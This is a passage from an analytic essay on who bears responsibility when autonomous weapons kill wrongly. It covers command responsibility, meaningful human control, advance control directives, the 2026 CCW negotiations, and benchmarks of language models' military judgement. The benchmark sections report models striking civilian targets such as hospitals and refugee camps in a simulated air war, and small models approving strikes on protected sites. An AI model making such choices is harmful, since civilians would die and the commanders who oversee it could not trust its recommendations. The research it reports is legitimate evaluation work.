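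Marcus Schulzke proposed in 2013 dividing responsibility among the developers and the people in the chain of command, in proportion to what each contributed. Soldiers already act within limits that politicians and generals set, and autonomous weapons would too. In the case of the medics, this means examining the conduct of the people who chose the training images, decided that the tests were sufficient, and approved the weapon for use near medics. Often at least one of them was careless, but if nobody was, there is no blame to divide.

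Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, disputes Sparrow's assumption that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. He points to Steven Green, an American soldier who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and killed her family. Green had told fellow soldiers, a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a form for the combat stress team, he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". His leaders kept him on duty. Schieman blames them for that, but thinks Green is no less guilty as a result. If two people can both be fully to blame, a commander isn't cleared just because a weapon made the final choice.

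Green's case fits a weapon whose faults its commander has seen and ignored. It fits the medics less well, because the officer had no such warning. Schieman accepts that autonomous weapons will demand more foresight and competence from commanders than earlier weapons did. He worries that many people may come to share the blame for wrongful killings by machines acting on their behalf.

Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, denies that there is any moral gap. Miller argues that politicians and commanders who deployed a weapon when they knew, or should have known, that its results would be unpredictable are morally responsible for the bad ones. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share this responsibility.

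Taken literally, this would make a surgeon responsible for every complication, since surgeons also know that operations can go wrong in ways they can't foresee. Miller's position is more reasonable if blame depends on how much unpredictability people accepted. Miller lists factors that affect this, including whether the weapon can keep learning during a mission, how much explosive it carries, how far it can travel and whether civilians are nearby. The officer with the swarm over empty trenches does fairly well by these measures, so the medics' deaths may be bad luck after all.

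Miller also limits who shares responsibility. In his example, a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts study the drone's video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They act jointly because each does their part toward a shared end and relies on the others to share it. Nvidia, which made the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone, does not fit this description. According to Kramer, the company says it sells that computer to students, developers and startups, and it does not sell it in Russia, though resellers do. The engineers who trained the drone to recognise propane tanks would find it harder to claim a different end.

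Someone can deny that there is a responsibility gap without defending the weapons. Miller wants to prohibit weapons that nobody can stop once they are active, and says it is hard to see a reason for designing one when a supervised version is possible. One reason for armies is that an enemy can jam the link that the supervisor needs.

### What a record can settle

Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that software can make it easier to hold people to account. It has always been hard to reconstruct why people under stress decided as they did, whereas a system can log the information it used and the options it rejected. He attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than to the technology itself. The Iran Air inquiry supports his argument, because the ship's recordings let investigators correct what the crew remembered.

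The swarm near Chasiv Yar had no video link, and a drone that explodes may destroy its own log. Small Wars Journal warns that such weapons may leave too little evidence for anyone to check whether an attack was lawful, which also makes violations easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned what the drones had been trained to attack partly because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. An army that wanted to avoid questions would encrypt its drones' computers. Someone may therefore be responsible for a death even though nobody can find out who, and a requirement to keep protected logs would help.

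Logs help less with the moral question. Filler himself separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, a person's duty to answer for it. A log might show that the drone classified the stretcher as a rocket launcher with 94 per cent confidence. To decide whether anyone should have expected that mistake, investigators would need the test reports and the minutes of the weapon's approval meetings.

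Filler would close the rest of the responsibility gap by keeping some weapons out of use. He thinks commanders should not be allowed to use a system if they can't reliably understand how it will behave where they mean to use it, and that they are culpable if they use it anyway. Sparrow would agree about those weapons, but the two differ over whether any autonomous weapon can be predictable enough.

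### Accepting responsibility in advance

In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed closing the responsibility gap with what they call a "moral gambit". As Chomanski describes the proposal, an army may use an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for what it does, including what nobody could have predicted. The person must understand the risks and accept them willingly, so a superior cannot order anyone to accept them. Taddeo and Blanchard also want weapons whose workings people can interpret, an analysis of risks and benefits before each use, regular audits and a procedure for correcting mistakes. They limit the gambit to weapons that are not meant to kill, so it could not have justified the Ukrainian test.

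Agreeing to take the blame may not make a person blameworthy. A mother who offers to take the blame for her son's theft does not become the thief. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that using the weapon is the officer's own act, and that the officer is responsible for taking the gamble. But suppose two officers take the same gamble with the same care, and only one of the weapons injures a civilian. If the officers are to blame for gambling, they seem equally to blame. If only the officer whose weapon injured the civilian is to blame, the blame depends on something neither officer controlled.

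Chomanski's objection concerns how armies treat officers who accept responsibility for a weapon that then does serious damage. He imagines Jay, a senior officer in this position, and thinks that probably nothing would happen to him. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, along with seven children and two other adults. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to prevent an attack, then admitted it was a tragic mistake. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary agreed.

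Chomanski thinks the structure of military justice makes such outcomes likely. He cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American investigations relied largely on soldiers' own accounts and that a commander could stop a prosecution. Congress has since changed part of this, and since the end of 2023 independent military prosecutors have decided whether to bring charges of murder and manslaughter. But they still depend on somebody reporting the death. Outsiders can't easily make up for that. Chomanski notes that only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010.

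The Kabul strike is strong evidence that armies are lenient with their own members, but it is no evidence that autonomous weapons make accountability worse, because people made the decision. Chomanski also grants that accepting responsibility would still mean something even if the army took no action against Jay, because he might blame himself and others might blame him publicly. But if an army did punish officers who lost the gamble, few sensible officers would volunteer.

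### Command responsibility in law

One of the two main ways to convict a commander over the medics is to charge the commander directly and prove intent. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have read such awareness as virtual certainty. A commander who expects a 39 per cent chance that a weapon will wrongly kill people during a campaign falls well short of that standard. Using the weapon without a very good reason would still be morally reckless, and most people would blame the commander.

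Other courts have required less. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The size of the legal gap therefore depends partly on which court hears the case.

The other route is command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes they did not order. It has three requirements:

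- The commander had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime.
- The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so.
- The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crime, or to report or punish it.

Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. If a weapon cannot intend anything, it cannot commit a crime, so the commander has not failed to prevent one. This would exclude even a commander who ignored warnings about the weapon, although the doctrine's "should have known" standard seems to fit that case. Schieman reasonably uses the doctrine as a moral comparison, but a judge at the International Criminal Court can't do the same, because the Rome Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy.

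In the best-known early case, an American military commission in 1945 sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for massacres by his troops in the Philippines. His lawyers argued that the American advance had cut off his communications with them, and critics have objected ever since that nobody proved he knew about the massacres. The modern requirement of knowledge gives commanders some protection from such a verdict. An officer who launches drones without a communications link can't know what they are doing, and so might escape conviction despite having chosen to be cut off.

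Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that some lawyers disagree and think existing law already makes operators answerable for the weapons they deploy. He proposes a treaty that would put enforceable duties on states and make companies liable for the systems they build. The medics' families could then get compensation without proof of anyone's intent, but this would not establish whether anyone had done wrong. Courts have good reasons to demand more proof before imprisoning someone than a person needs before blaming them, so someone can be morally responsible even when nobody can be held legally responsible.

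### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry, that someone who had little control over what happened will take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for an accident, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

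One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Much of the public discussion was about the serious mistakes they made. She points out that years of automation had also given pilots less practice at the skills they needed.

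In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had found that the driver was watching a video on a phone, and that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The driver was at fault, but others had also made the crash more likely.

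People can easily mistake a crumple zone for a solution to the responsibility gap, since in both cases the public wants someone to blame. The philosopher John Danaher argues that if people want to punish somebody for what a robot did, and nobody deserves it, they may settle for a scapegoat. Filler describes a similar drift in armies, where operators become liable for systems they can't practically stop, while senior leaders say they had too little knowledge and control. Using ignorance as an excuse gives leaders a reason to avoid learning more about the systems.

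Keeping a person in the loop can make this worse. If the officer at the base has 7 seconds to decide and approves a launch that hits a friendly jet, the log will record who pressed the button and when. It probably won't record who bought a radar that left so little time, or who decided that the screen should read "probable missile, engage". An inquiry that starts from the log will reach the officer first, so it also needs the records of the purchase, the tests and the settings.

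## How a commander could stay responsible when there is no time to decide

The commander who switched the system on may have had hours to think, even if the officer operating it has only 7 seconds. Many soldiers and some philosophers therefore think a person can make the necessary judgement earlier, by deciding what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long. On this view, the commander can be responsible for an attack that happened too fast for anyone to approve, because of what the commander decided and could have known. Under Taddeo and Blanchard's "moral gambit", by contrast, responsibility comes from an offer to take the blame.

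### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, lists the requirements that definitions of it usually include. Operators need training and enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings. The weapon must be predictable, reliable and well tested, and somebody must be able to intervene in time. An air defence officer will often be unable to intervene in time.

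In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account that does not depend on anyone intervening. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: its actions trace back to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understands what it can do and understands that others may fairly blame them for its effects.

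A thermostat set to 20 degrees tracks its owner's wish for a warm room, although nobody touches it all day. An ordinary thermostat doesn't track the owner's wish to save money when the house is empty. Pressing a button to approve every target isn't enough for tracking. If the software picks targets without accounting for civilians, the attacks don't track the operator's wish to spare them.

The tracking condition depends on which reasons count as "relevant". The Ukrainian swarm that was meant to kill everyone in a field would respond perfectly to a commander who wanted everyone there dead, but it meets the condition only if killing them was justified. Judging whether a weapon is under control therefore requires first taking a view on what it ought to do. Two armies that disagree about proportionality could disagree about whether the same weapon is under control.

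Tracing can fail because different people hold different parts of the relevant knowledge. An engineer may know that the software makes more mistakes in heavy rain, while a ship's captain knows which ferries cross the strait. If they never talk, it may be that no single person understands what the weapon will do there in that weather. A navy can fix this by telling captains that rain makes the software less reliable, provided the engineers know it.

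### Thirty minutes at sea

The captain of a warship expects a missile attack from the coast. At 14:00 the captain authorises the ship's defences to fire without further approval until 14:30, but only at incoming missiles and only in a wedge of sky that reaches 20 kilometres towards the coast.

A radar measures an object's height and speed, not whether it is a missile, so the authorisation has to define targets by those measurements. In this invented example, the defences may attack an object heading for the ship if it is below 100 metres and faster than 200 metres per second, or if it is faster than 600 metres per second at any height. The first rule covers missiles that skim the sea, and the second covers faster ones that dive from above.

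At 14:22 an airliner enters the wedge at 9,000 metres, flying at 250 metres per second. It fits neither description, so the defences hold fire. The captain wants to stop missiles and spare passengers, and height and speed are a good way to tell missiles from airliners in this wedge. But the defences would attack a friendly jet coming home at 60 metres and 250 metres per second, because it would fit a description. The captain therefore has to keep friendly pilots out of the wedge or add an identification check, which may fail as it did for the British Tornado in 2003.

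A captain worried about slower missiles diving from above might remove the height limit, so that anything heading for the ship at more than 200 metres per second becomes a target. If the airliner's route passes over the ship, the defences will shoot the airliner down. The captain chose that setting, understood it and could have looked up the route, so the captain is to blame, even though nobody made a decision at 14:22.

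How long an authorisation can safely last depends on how far ahead the captain can see:

distance an aircraft can cover = its speed × length of the authorisation

An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 450 kilometres in 30 minutes. The one that reached the wedge at 14:22 was 330 kilometres away from it when the captain gave the order. If the ship's radar can detect high-flying aircraft 170 kilometres away, an airliner that has just come into range needs 10 minutes to fly the 150 kilometres to the edge of the wedge. The captain can therefore justify an authorisation of about 10 minutes from what is visible at 14:00. For a longer one, the captain needs flight schedules or someone to keep watching.

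A crew member who keeps watching also gets 10 minutes' warning of the airliner, which gives the captain time to decide whether to suspend the authorisation while it passes. During the suspension, a person would have to approve each shot, so the ship would be less well protected. If the airliner crosses 20 kilometres of the wedge, the suspension would last 80 seconds.

Even a rule that allows attacks only on missiles does not account for bystanders, and a real missile may arrive while the airliner is overhead. In October 2001 a Ukrainian air defence missile, fired at a target drone in an exercise, flew on and hit a Russian airliner over the Black Sea, killing all 78 people on board. The captain could order the defences to hold fire whenever an airliner is near the interceptor's path, but then the incoming missile might kill much of the crew. Choosing between these risks is a judgement about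 proportionality, and the captain has to make it at 14:00 or leave it to whoever is at the console at 14:22.

Finally, even if the captain does everything right, the airliner may still be shot down because a faulty radar reports its height as 60 metres. Investigators would then look at the people who built, tested and approved the radar. If those people were also careful, the deaths may be an accident in Himmelreich's sense rather than a responsibility gap.

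### Directives written in advance

Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders set out such authorisations in an "advance control directive". The idea is based on the medical advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide. A commander would similarly decide in advance about later actions, and would be responsible for the harm those actions cause.

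How a commander prepares a directive matters more than signing it, just as a patient's directive carries more legal weight after repeated conversations with medical experts than after only one. Devitt applies the usual conditions for moral responsibility to the commander who signs. If a staff officer withholds test results to get the directive signed, the commander does not sign freely in the sense that responsibility requires. Writing a directive also takes some unusual skills, including reasoning about probabilities and knowing what conditions will make the machine stop.

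Devitt would use simulation to show the machine's actions at a speed people can follow. A missile attack that takes 25 seconds could play out over ten minutes, with pauses for the captain to ask why the software classified an object as it did. For an undersea drone that does almost nothing for weeks, the simulation would run faster than real time, so the commander sees its few important decisions before losing interest. Commanders of swarms would study the results of many simulated runs.

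As Devitt acknowledges, the medical precedent is not encouraging. Much evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover what actually happens. War is at least as hard to plan. Devitt mentions the 1982 battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led to disaster for the British. Devitt answers that engineers can limit a machine to functions people can plan for, and that the machine will not depart from what the commander authorised. This is more plausible for a ship's missile defences than for a drone searching for fighters among houses. It also has a drawback, because the weapon will carry on when the situation is not the one the commander planned for, whereas a relative at the bedside may notice that the directive was written for different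 circumstances.

Consent is a larger difference between the two cases. Doctors follow a patient's directive because it concerns the patient's own body, whereas a captain signs one that affects other people, including the airliner's passengers, who have not agreed to it. The medical comparison helps explain how an earlier decision can govern a later act, but the captain's right to put those passengers at risk has to come from something other than consent, such as the laws of war. Devitt discusses a milder version of this objection, that commanders may take the process less seriously because they are not risking their own bodies, and replies that they still risk legal responsibility and lasting moral injury.

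Devitt also wants directives to cover failures to act. An autonomous vessel might pass a boat of stranded civilians that it could help only by revealing its position. A directive that lists only permitted targets would not cover this case.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think the word "control" is part of the problem, because it implies that machines have little autonomy and people manage every step. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modeled on mission command, a philosophy that dates back about 150 years to the Prussian army and that many Western armed forces claim to follow. A commander explains an operation's purpose, the intended result and the acceptable risk, then leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve that result.

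A sergeant might be ordered to hold a bridge until dark so that refugees can cross. If the refugees take another road, the sergeant can move the squad there without asking, because the sergeant knows why the squad was holding the bridge. If the order had been only to hold the bridge, the squad would have stayed in the wrong place.

Mission command requires mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem and what Australian doctrine calls "disciplined initiative", all of which machines may lack. Hepworth and colleagues assess whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for a number of them they answer "yes and no", depending on the context. A sergeant can also be to blame for misusing the freedom that mission command gives. If a machine misreads an order that any competent sergeant would have understood, there is no sergeant to share the blame, and the commander may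 not be at fault either.

Devitt also writes of meaningful human command, but bases it on mission command, which works by giving subordinates more freedom. A directive keeps the commander responsible by removing the machine's freedom. The captain can predict what the ship's defences will do because they cannot act on their own initiative. If they could reinterpret the order to protect the ship, they might attack an aircraft outside the wedge.

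### Saving judgement for later

If judgement can run out, as Wood and Rebera suggest, a commander has a reason to delegate even decisions that a person could still make. The captain hands over missile defence for 30 minutes to save judgement for things that numbers cannot settle, such as a fishing boat behaving oddly. The captain of the USS Vincennes was fighting gunboats while deciding whether an approaching aircraft was a threat. If he had delegated some of that work, he might have looked more carefully at the rest.

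Shorter authorisations would also demand more of the captain's attention. Three periods of 10 minutes would keep the captain's information fresher than one of 30, but the captain would have to stop and check the sky at 14:10 and 14:20, perhaps in the middle of a fight. Splitting up the authorisation gains nothing if the captain renews it without looking.

It is unclear how literally to take the comparison with a resource. A popular theory in psychology held that self-control runs down with use, but when 23 laboratories tested it together on more than 2,000 people in 2016, they found almost no effect. Wood and Rebera's argument does not depend on that theory, because lack of sleep and too many simultaneous tasks can impair decisions in other ways. But a captain can only guess how much judgement is left.

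Wood and Rebera also describe a problem for anyone who sets limits in advance. If an opaque system flags an unarmed man as a threat, a person who reviews the video can catch the mistake. If the same software runs in an autonomous weapon, there is no review. Its users can't set a limit to prevent the mistake either, because they may not know the software could make it. The ship's defences largely avoid this problem because they rely on heights and speeds, which the captain can understand. If they used a learned classifier instead, the captain could still confine its mistakes to one wedge of sky and half an hour, but not predict what they would be.

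### The person as part of the system

Schwarz, a scholar at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that formally supervising an AI targeting system gives people real control over it. Governments usually treat a weapon as a neutral tool whose user decides how to use it. Schwarz argues that AI targeting systems shape what their users notice, which options they consider and what they think a good decision looks like, so the user becomes part of the system instead of its controller.

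Schwarz divides the limits on control into cognitive, epistemic and temporal. The cognitive limit is that people deal with complex systems through interfaces that direct their attention and narrow their choices. The epistemic limit is that people can tell a neural network what outcome they want but can't necessarily follow how it gets there. The temporal limit is that the machine works much faster than a person can think.

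Schwarz gives the example of ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times as fast as crews could by hand. The system gives the gunner a list of "objects of interest", and the gunner decides whether to fire. But the gunner chooses from that list, and the army has equipped the vehicle this way for speed.

A captain who restricts the defences in advance avoids most of the temporal limit. The epistemic limit remains if the defences use a classifier that nobody can interpret. The cognitive limit applies earlier, when the captain authorises the defences, probably on a screen whose design can influence the choice. If the first option is "all threats, all sectors, until cancelled" and selecting a single narrow sector takes six menus, a busy captain will be tempted to choose the first. Simulation could have a similar effect, since a captain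 who has rehearsed against a thousand simulated attacks will tend to expect the kinds of attack that the programmers thought of.

Schwarz is persuasive about how much equipment influences people, but influence does not always remove responsibility. Maps, radar screens and staff briefings have long shaped what commanders notice, and people still blame commanders for careless orders. An army can also reduce the influence, for example by making the narrowest authorisation the default, though an army that bought the system to shoot faster may not want to.

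### Plans that nobody can explain

Decision aids create a different difficulty, which can arise even when a commander has hours to think. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and by the program's estimate a human would have played it only 1 time in 10,000. Later commentary credited it with winning the game. Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects software that recommends military plans to have it too.

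Simulated combat already shows signs of this. An AI that beat a human pilot 5–0 in dogfights tended to shoot while flying straight at its opponent, a manoeuvre forbidden in training because it is so dangerous for pilots.

A decision aid might recommend that a captain turn off the ship's radar and sail towards the coast, when neither the captain nor anyone on the staff can see why. Refusing is easy to defend by ordinary professional standards, but the ship may lose a decisive advantage. If the captain agrees, the crew's lives depend on a plan that nobody on board understands.

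The captain is also more likely to be held to account for following a bad plan than for rejecting a brilliant one, because investigators will ask why the captain followed a plan that failed, while nobody may ever learn that a rejected plan would have worked. Cautious captains will therefore tend to refuse, at least until they start losing to an enemy who accepts such plans.

A good record could justify trusting the aid, but only its record on surprising plans would help much. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played itself 4.9 million times, and the rules of Go settled who had won each game. An army would have far less evidence. Suppose it collects 1,000 recommendations in exercises and 10 of them surprise the staff. If 8 of those 10 work, the observed success rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Exercises also only imitate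 war, so the results might differ in combat.

The goal that designers set for the software also matters. AlphaGo was designed only to win, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. A military decision aid designed the same way might recommend an action that would kill many more civilians to raise the chance of victory by one percentage point. The captain can set a limit on civilian harm in advance, but the limit will work only for harm that the software predicts.

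An unexplained plan is also hard to reconcile with proportionality. A commander who can't say what advantage a strike would bring can't weigh that advantage against the expected civilian harm. Following an unexplained plan is easier to justify when it only moves ships around an empty sea than when it involves bombing a village.

Simpson concludes that responsibility may have to be spread over several people even when a human is in the loop, and that decision aids can also leave gaps in which nobody is to blame.

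### What states have agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the expert group asked delegates whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. The captain's authorisation raises the same question.

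The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) seemed to imply that commanders could stay responsible. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide this, a person would assess the legal obligations, and users would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Users would have to be able to switch it off in time, or it would have to destroy or disable itself. The captain's authorisation covers the target, the time and the area, but sets no maximum number of engagements. A maximum would stop a faulty system from firing at one false target after another, but it could also leave the ship defenceless against a large attack.

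The draft also said that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and that people remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons. That covers the captain's decision at 14:00, but not who is to blame if everyone decided carefully and the airliner was still shot down.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains the report's definition, which covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it might even cover sensors that only sometimes feed data to a weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that a system's purpose does not matter, and that a weapon still counts if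 people choose a category of target and the weapon picks the individual objects. "Incoming missiles" is such a category, and missile defences can also kill a jet's crew, so the ship's defences seem to fall within the definition.

Delegates argued about the paragraph on human judgement until the last week. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters, and asked for the word "human" to apply to both judgement and control. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions within parameters a human had authorised earlier, without requiring constant direct human control. On Türkiye's reading, the captain's 30 minutes would be acceptable, although one state's statement does not bind the others. *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026) reported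 that the UN had defined the weapons but weakened control over them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross had already pointed out two gaps in the July draft. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Such objects stay military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon strikes it. The captain's authorisation would satisfy this rule, but the Russian drone aimed at propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would not.

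Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the adopted text covers human control before and during use, but once jamming cuts the link to a drone, only what people did before launch can count as human control. The captain, by contrast, has a radar picture throughout and can stop the defences. Setting limits in advance is therefore easier to defend when someone can still watch, even if they have no time to approve each shot.

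On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the convention agreed in Geneva to start developing an international instrument on these weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the decision uses the word "elaboration" because some governments objected to "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the process should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates. Decisions need consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open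 to negotiating one.

The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will not decide whether to make it binding until the drafting is finished.

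## Whether current AI systems can make these judgements

Most of these positions depend partly on whether a machine can judge military cases as well as a competent officer, which people can test. A system could match good human judges' verdicts in ordinary cases and still fail when a case is unfamiliar or an enemy is trying to fool it. It could also reach the right verdict for a reason no good judge would accept.

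The recent studies mostly test large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Air defence software and the detector in a drone work differently, so the results apply most directly to decision aids. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several decision aids that the US military has ordered, including Thunderforge, which uses language models to draft operations plans and compare courses of action.

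### Agreement with lawyers and philosophers

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison with military lawyers. It tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three experts in military law turned principles such as proportionality into checklists, and three language models used the checklists to mark the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended something lawful at 92 per cent of the points where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop did so at only 31 to 38.5 per cent, and often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

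All three models that did the marking were also among the nine being tested, so they partly marked their own work. To check the marking, the researchers compared five models with human experts on 27 scenarios. On average, the models agreed with the experts about whether a decision was lawful 89 per cent of the time with the checklist and 71 per cent without it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, agreed on 25 of the 27 scenarios with the checklist and 21 without it. The published percentages imply that 14 of the 27 decisions were unlawful, and that Claude, without the checklist, judged 4 of those lawful and 2 of the 13 lawful ones unlawful.

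This result does not clearly support either side of the argument about whether rules can capture moral judgement. The models did worse without a checklist, which suggests that they lacked some of the experts' judgement. But three lawyers wrote down enough of that judgement for a machine to apply it fairly well, at least in these cases. The sample is small, so Claude's true rate of agreement without the checklist could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 91 per cent. Li and colleagues do not report how often a single expert matches the consensus, so it is unclear whether 21 out of 27 is worse than a competent military lawyer would do.

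Philosophers have tested models on dilemmas outside war in more depth. For MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, they listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and leading models' essays covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these scores understate the models' ability, because nobody fits every relevant consideration into one essay. They asked models to write lists instead, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule that points should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' essay scores by an average of 18 points, so the earlier low scores were partly due to flaws in the lists.

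However, a list can score well simply by being long, and a model that can list considerations may not use them. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the small models, covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points but came last for lawful recommendations in WARBENCH. When asked for a plan of attack, it often left out considerations that it could name when asked for a list.

Non-experts can also be easy to impress. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes an experiment in which participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above an expert ethicist's. This is evidence that a model can sound wise, which could be a danger as well as a strength in a decision aid.

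### A simulated air war

A commander in a war makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Drinkall tested how AI models make such decisions in a simulated air war between six fictional countries, all played by the same model. Over 14 turns, each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Of the 30 available actions, 15 were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, setting the crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

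Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets as apparent breaches of distinction. Strikes on dual-use targets may be lawful, but they require a judgement about proportionality. To estimate harm, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks on similar targets. The expected number was 5 for a bridge, 64 for a commercial airport and 221 for a residential area.

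| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected casualties per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.5 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

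*The casualty figures cover only strikes on civilian and dual-use targets.*

Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Avoiding a refugee camp is easy when the list of targets also includes a military airbase, so the civilian strikes reveal little about how well the models make difficult judgements. But they show that the models sometimes broke a plain rule, which Arkin's ethical governor would have enforced with its list of forbidden attacks.

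The choice of model mattered more than the region. LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely than the other two to strike a civilian target at least once, while the differences in dual-use strikes were too small to be reliable. All three models accepted more harm as the war went on, which a test made up of single questions would have missed. The reason is harder to determine because each model played against copies of itself, so one country's harsher strikes may have provoked harsher strikes in return.

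Drinkall acknowledges that making half of the options strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the simulation left out chance events and uncertain information. No officers played the same game, and they might also have bombed more power stations as the war went on. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 also date from 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models, so the results do not establish what late-2026 systems would do. Military products can keep using old models, though. Scale AI built Defense Llama, a planning aid for the US military, on Meta's Llama 3.

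### Unfamiliar cases and false reports

The writer of a test case has often done much of the judging already. If the case mentions a hospital to the west, someone has noticed the hospital and decided that it was worth mentioning. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than ordinary people on standard written dilemmas, but several did significantly worse on new ones that buried the important facts among irrelevant details. This supports the claim that noticing what matters is a separate skill from reasoning about it, although the models tested were those available in mid-2025.

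Irrelevant details can also change a model's verdict. According to Zhu and Lazar's summary, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that unrelated emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Arkin hoped that machines would judge better because they feel no fear or anger. A language model may feel neither, but it learned from text by people who did, and emotional material in its input can still affect its answer.

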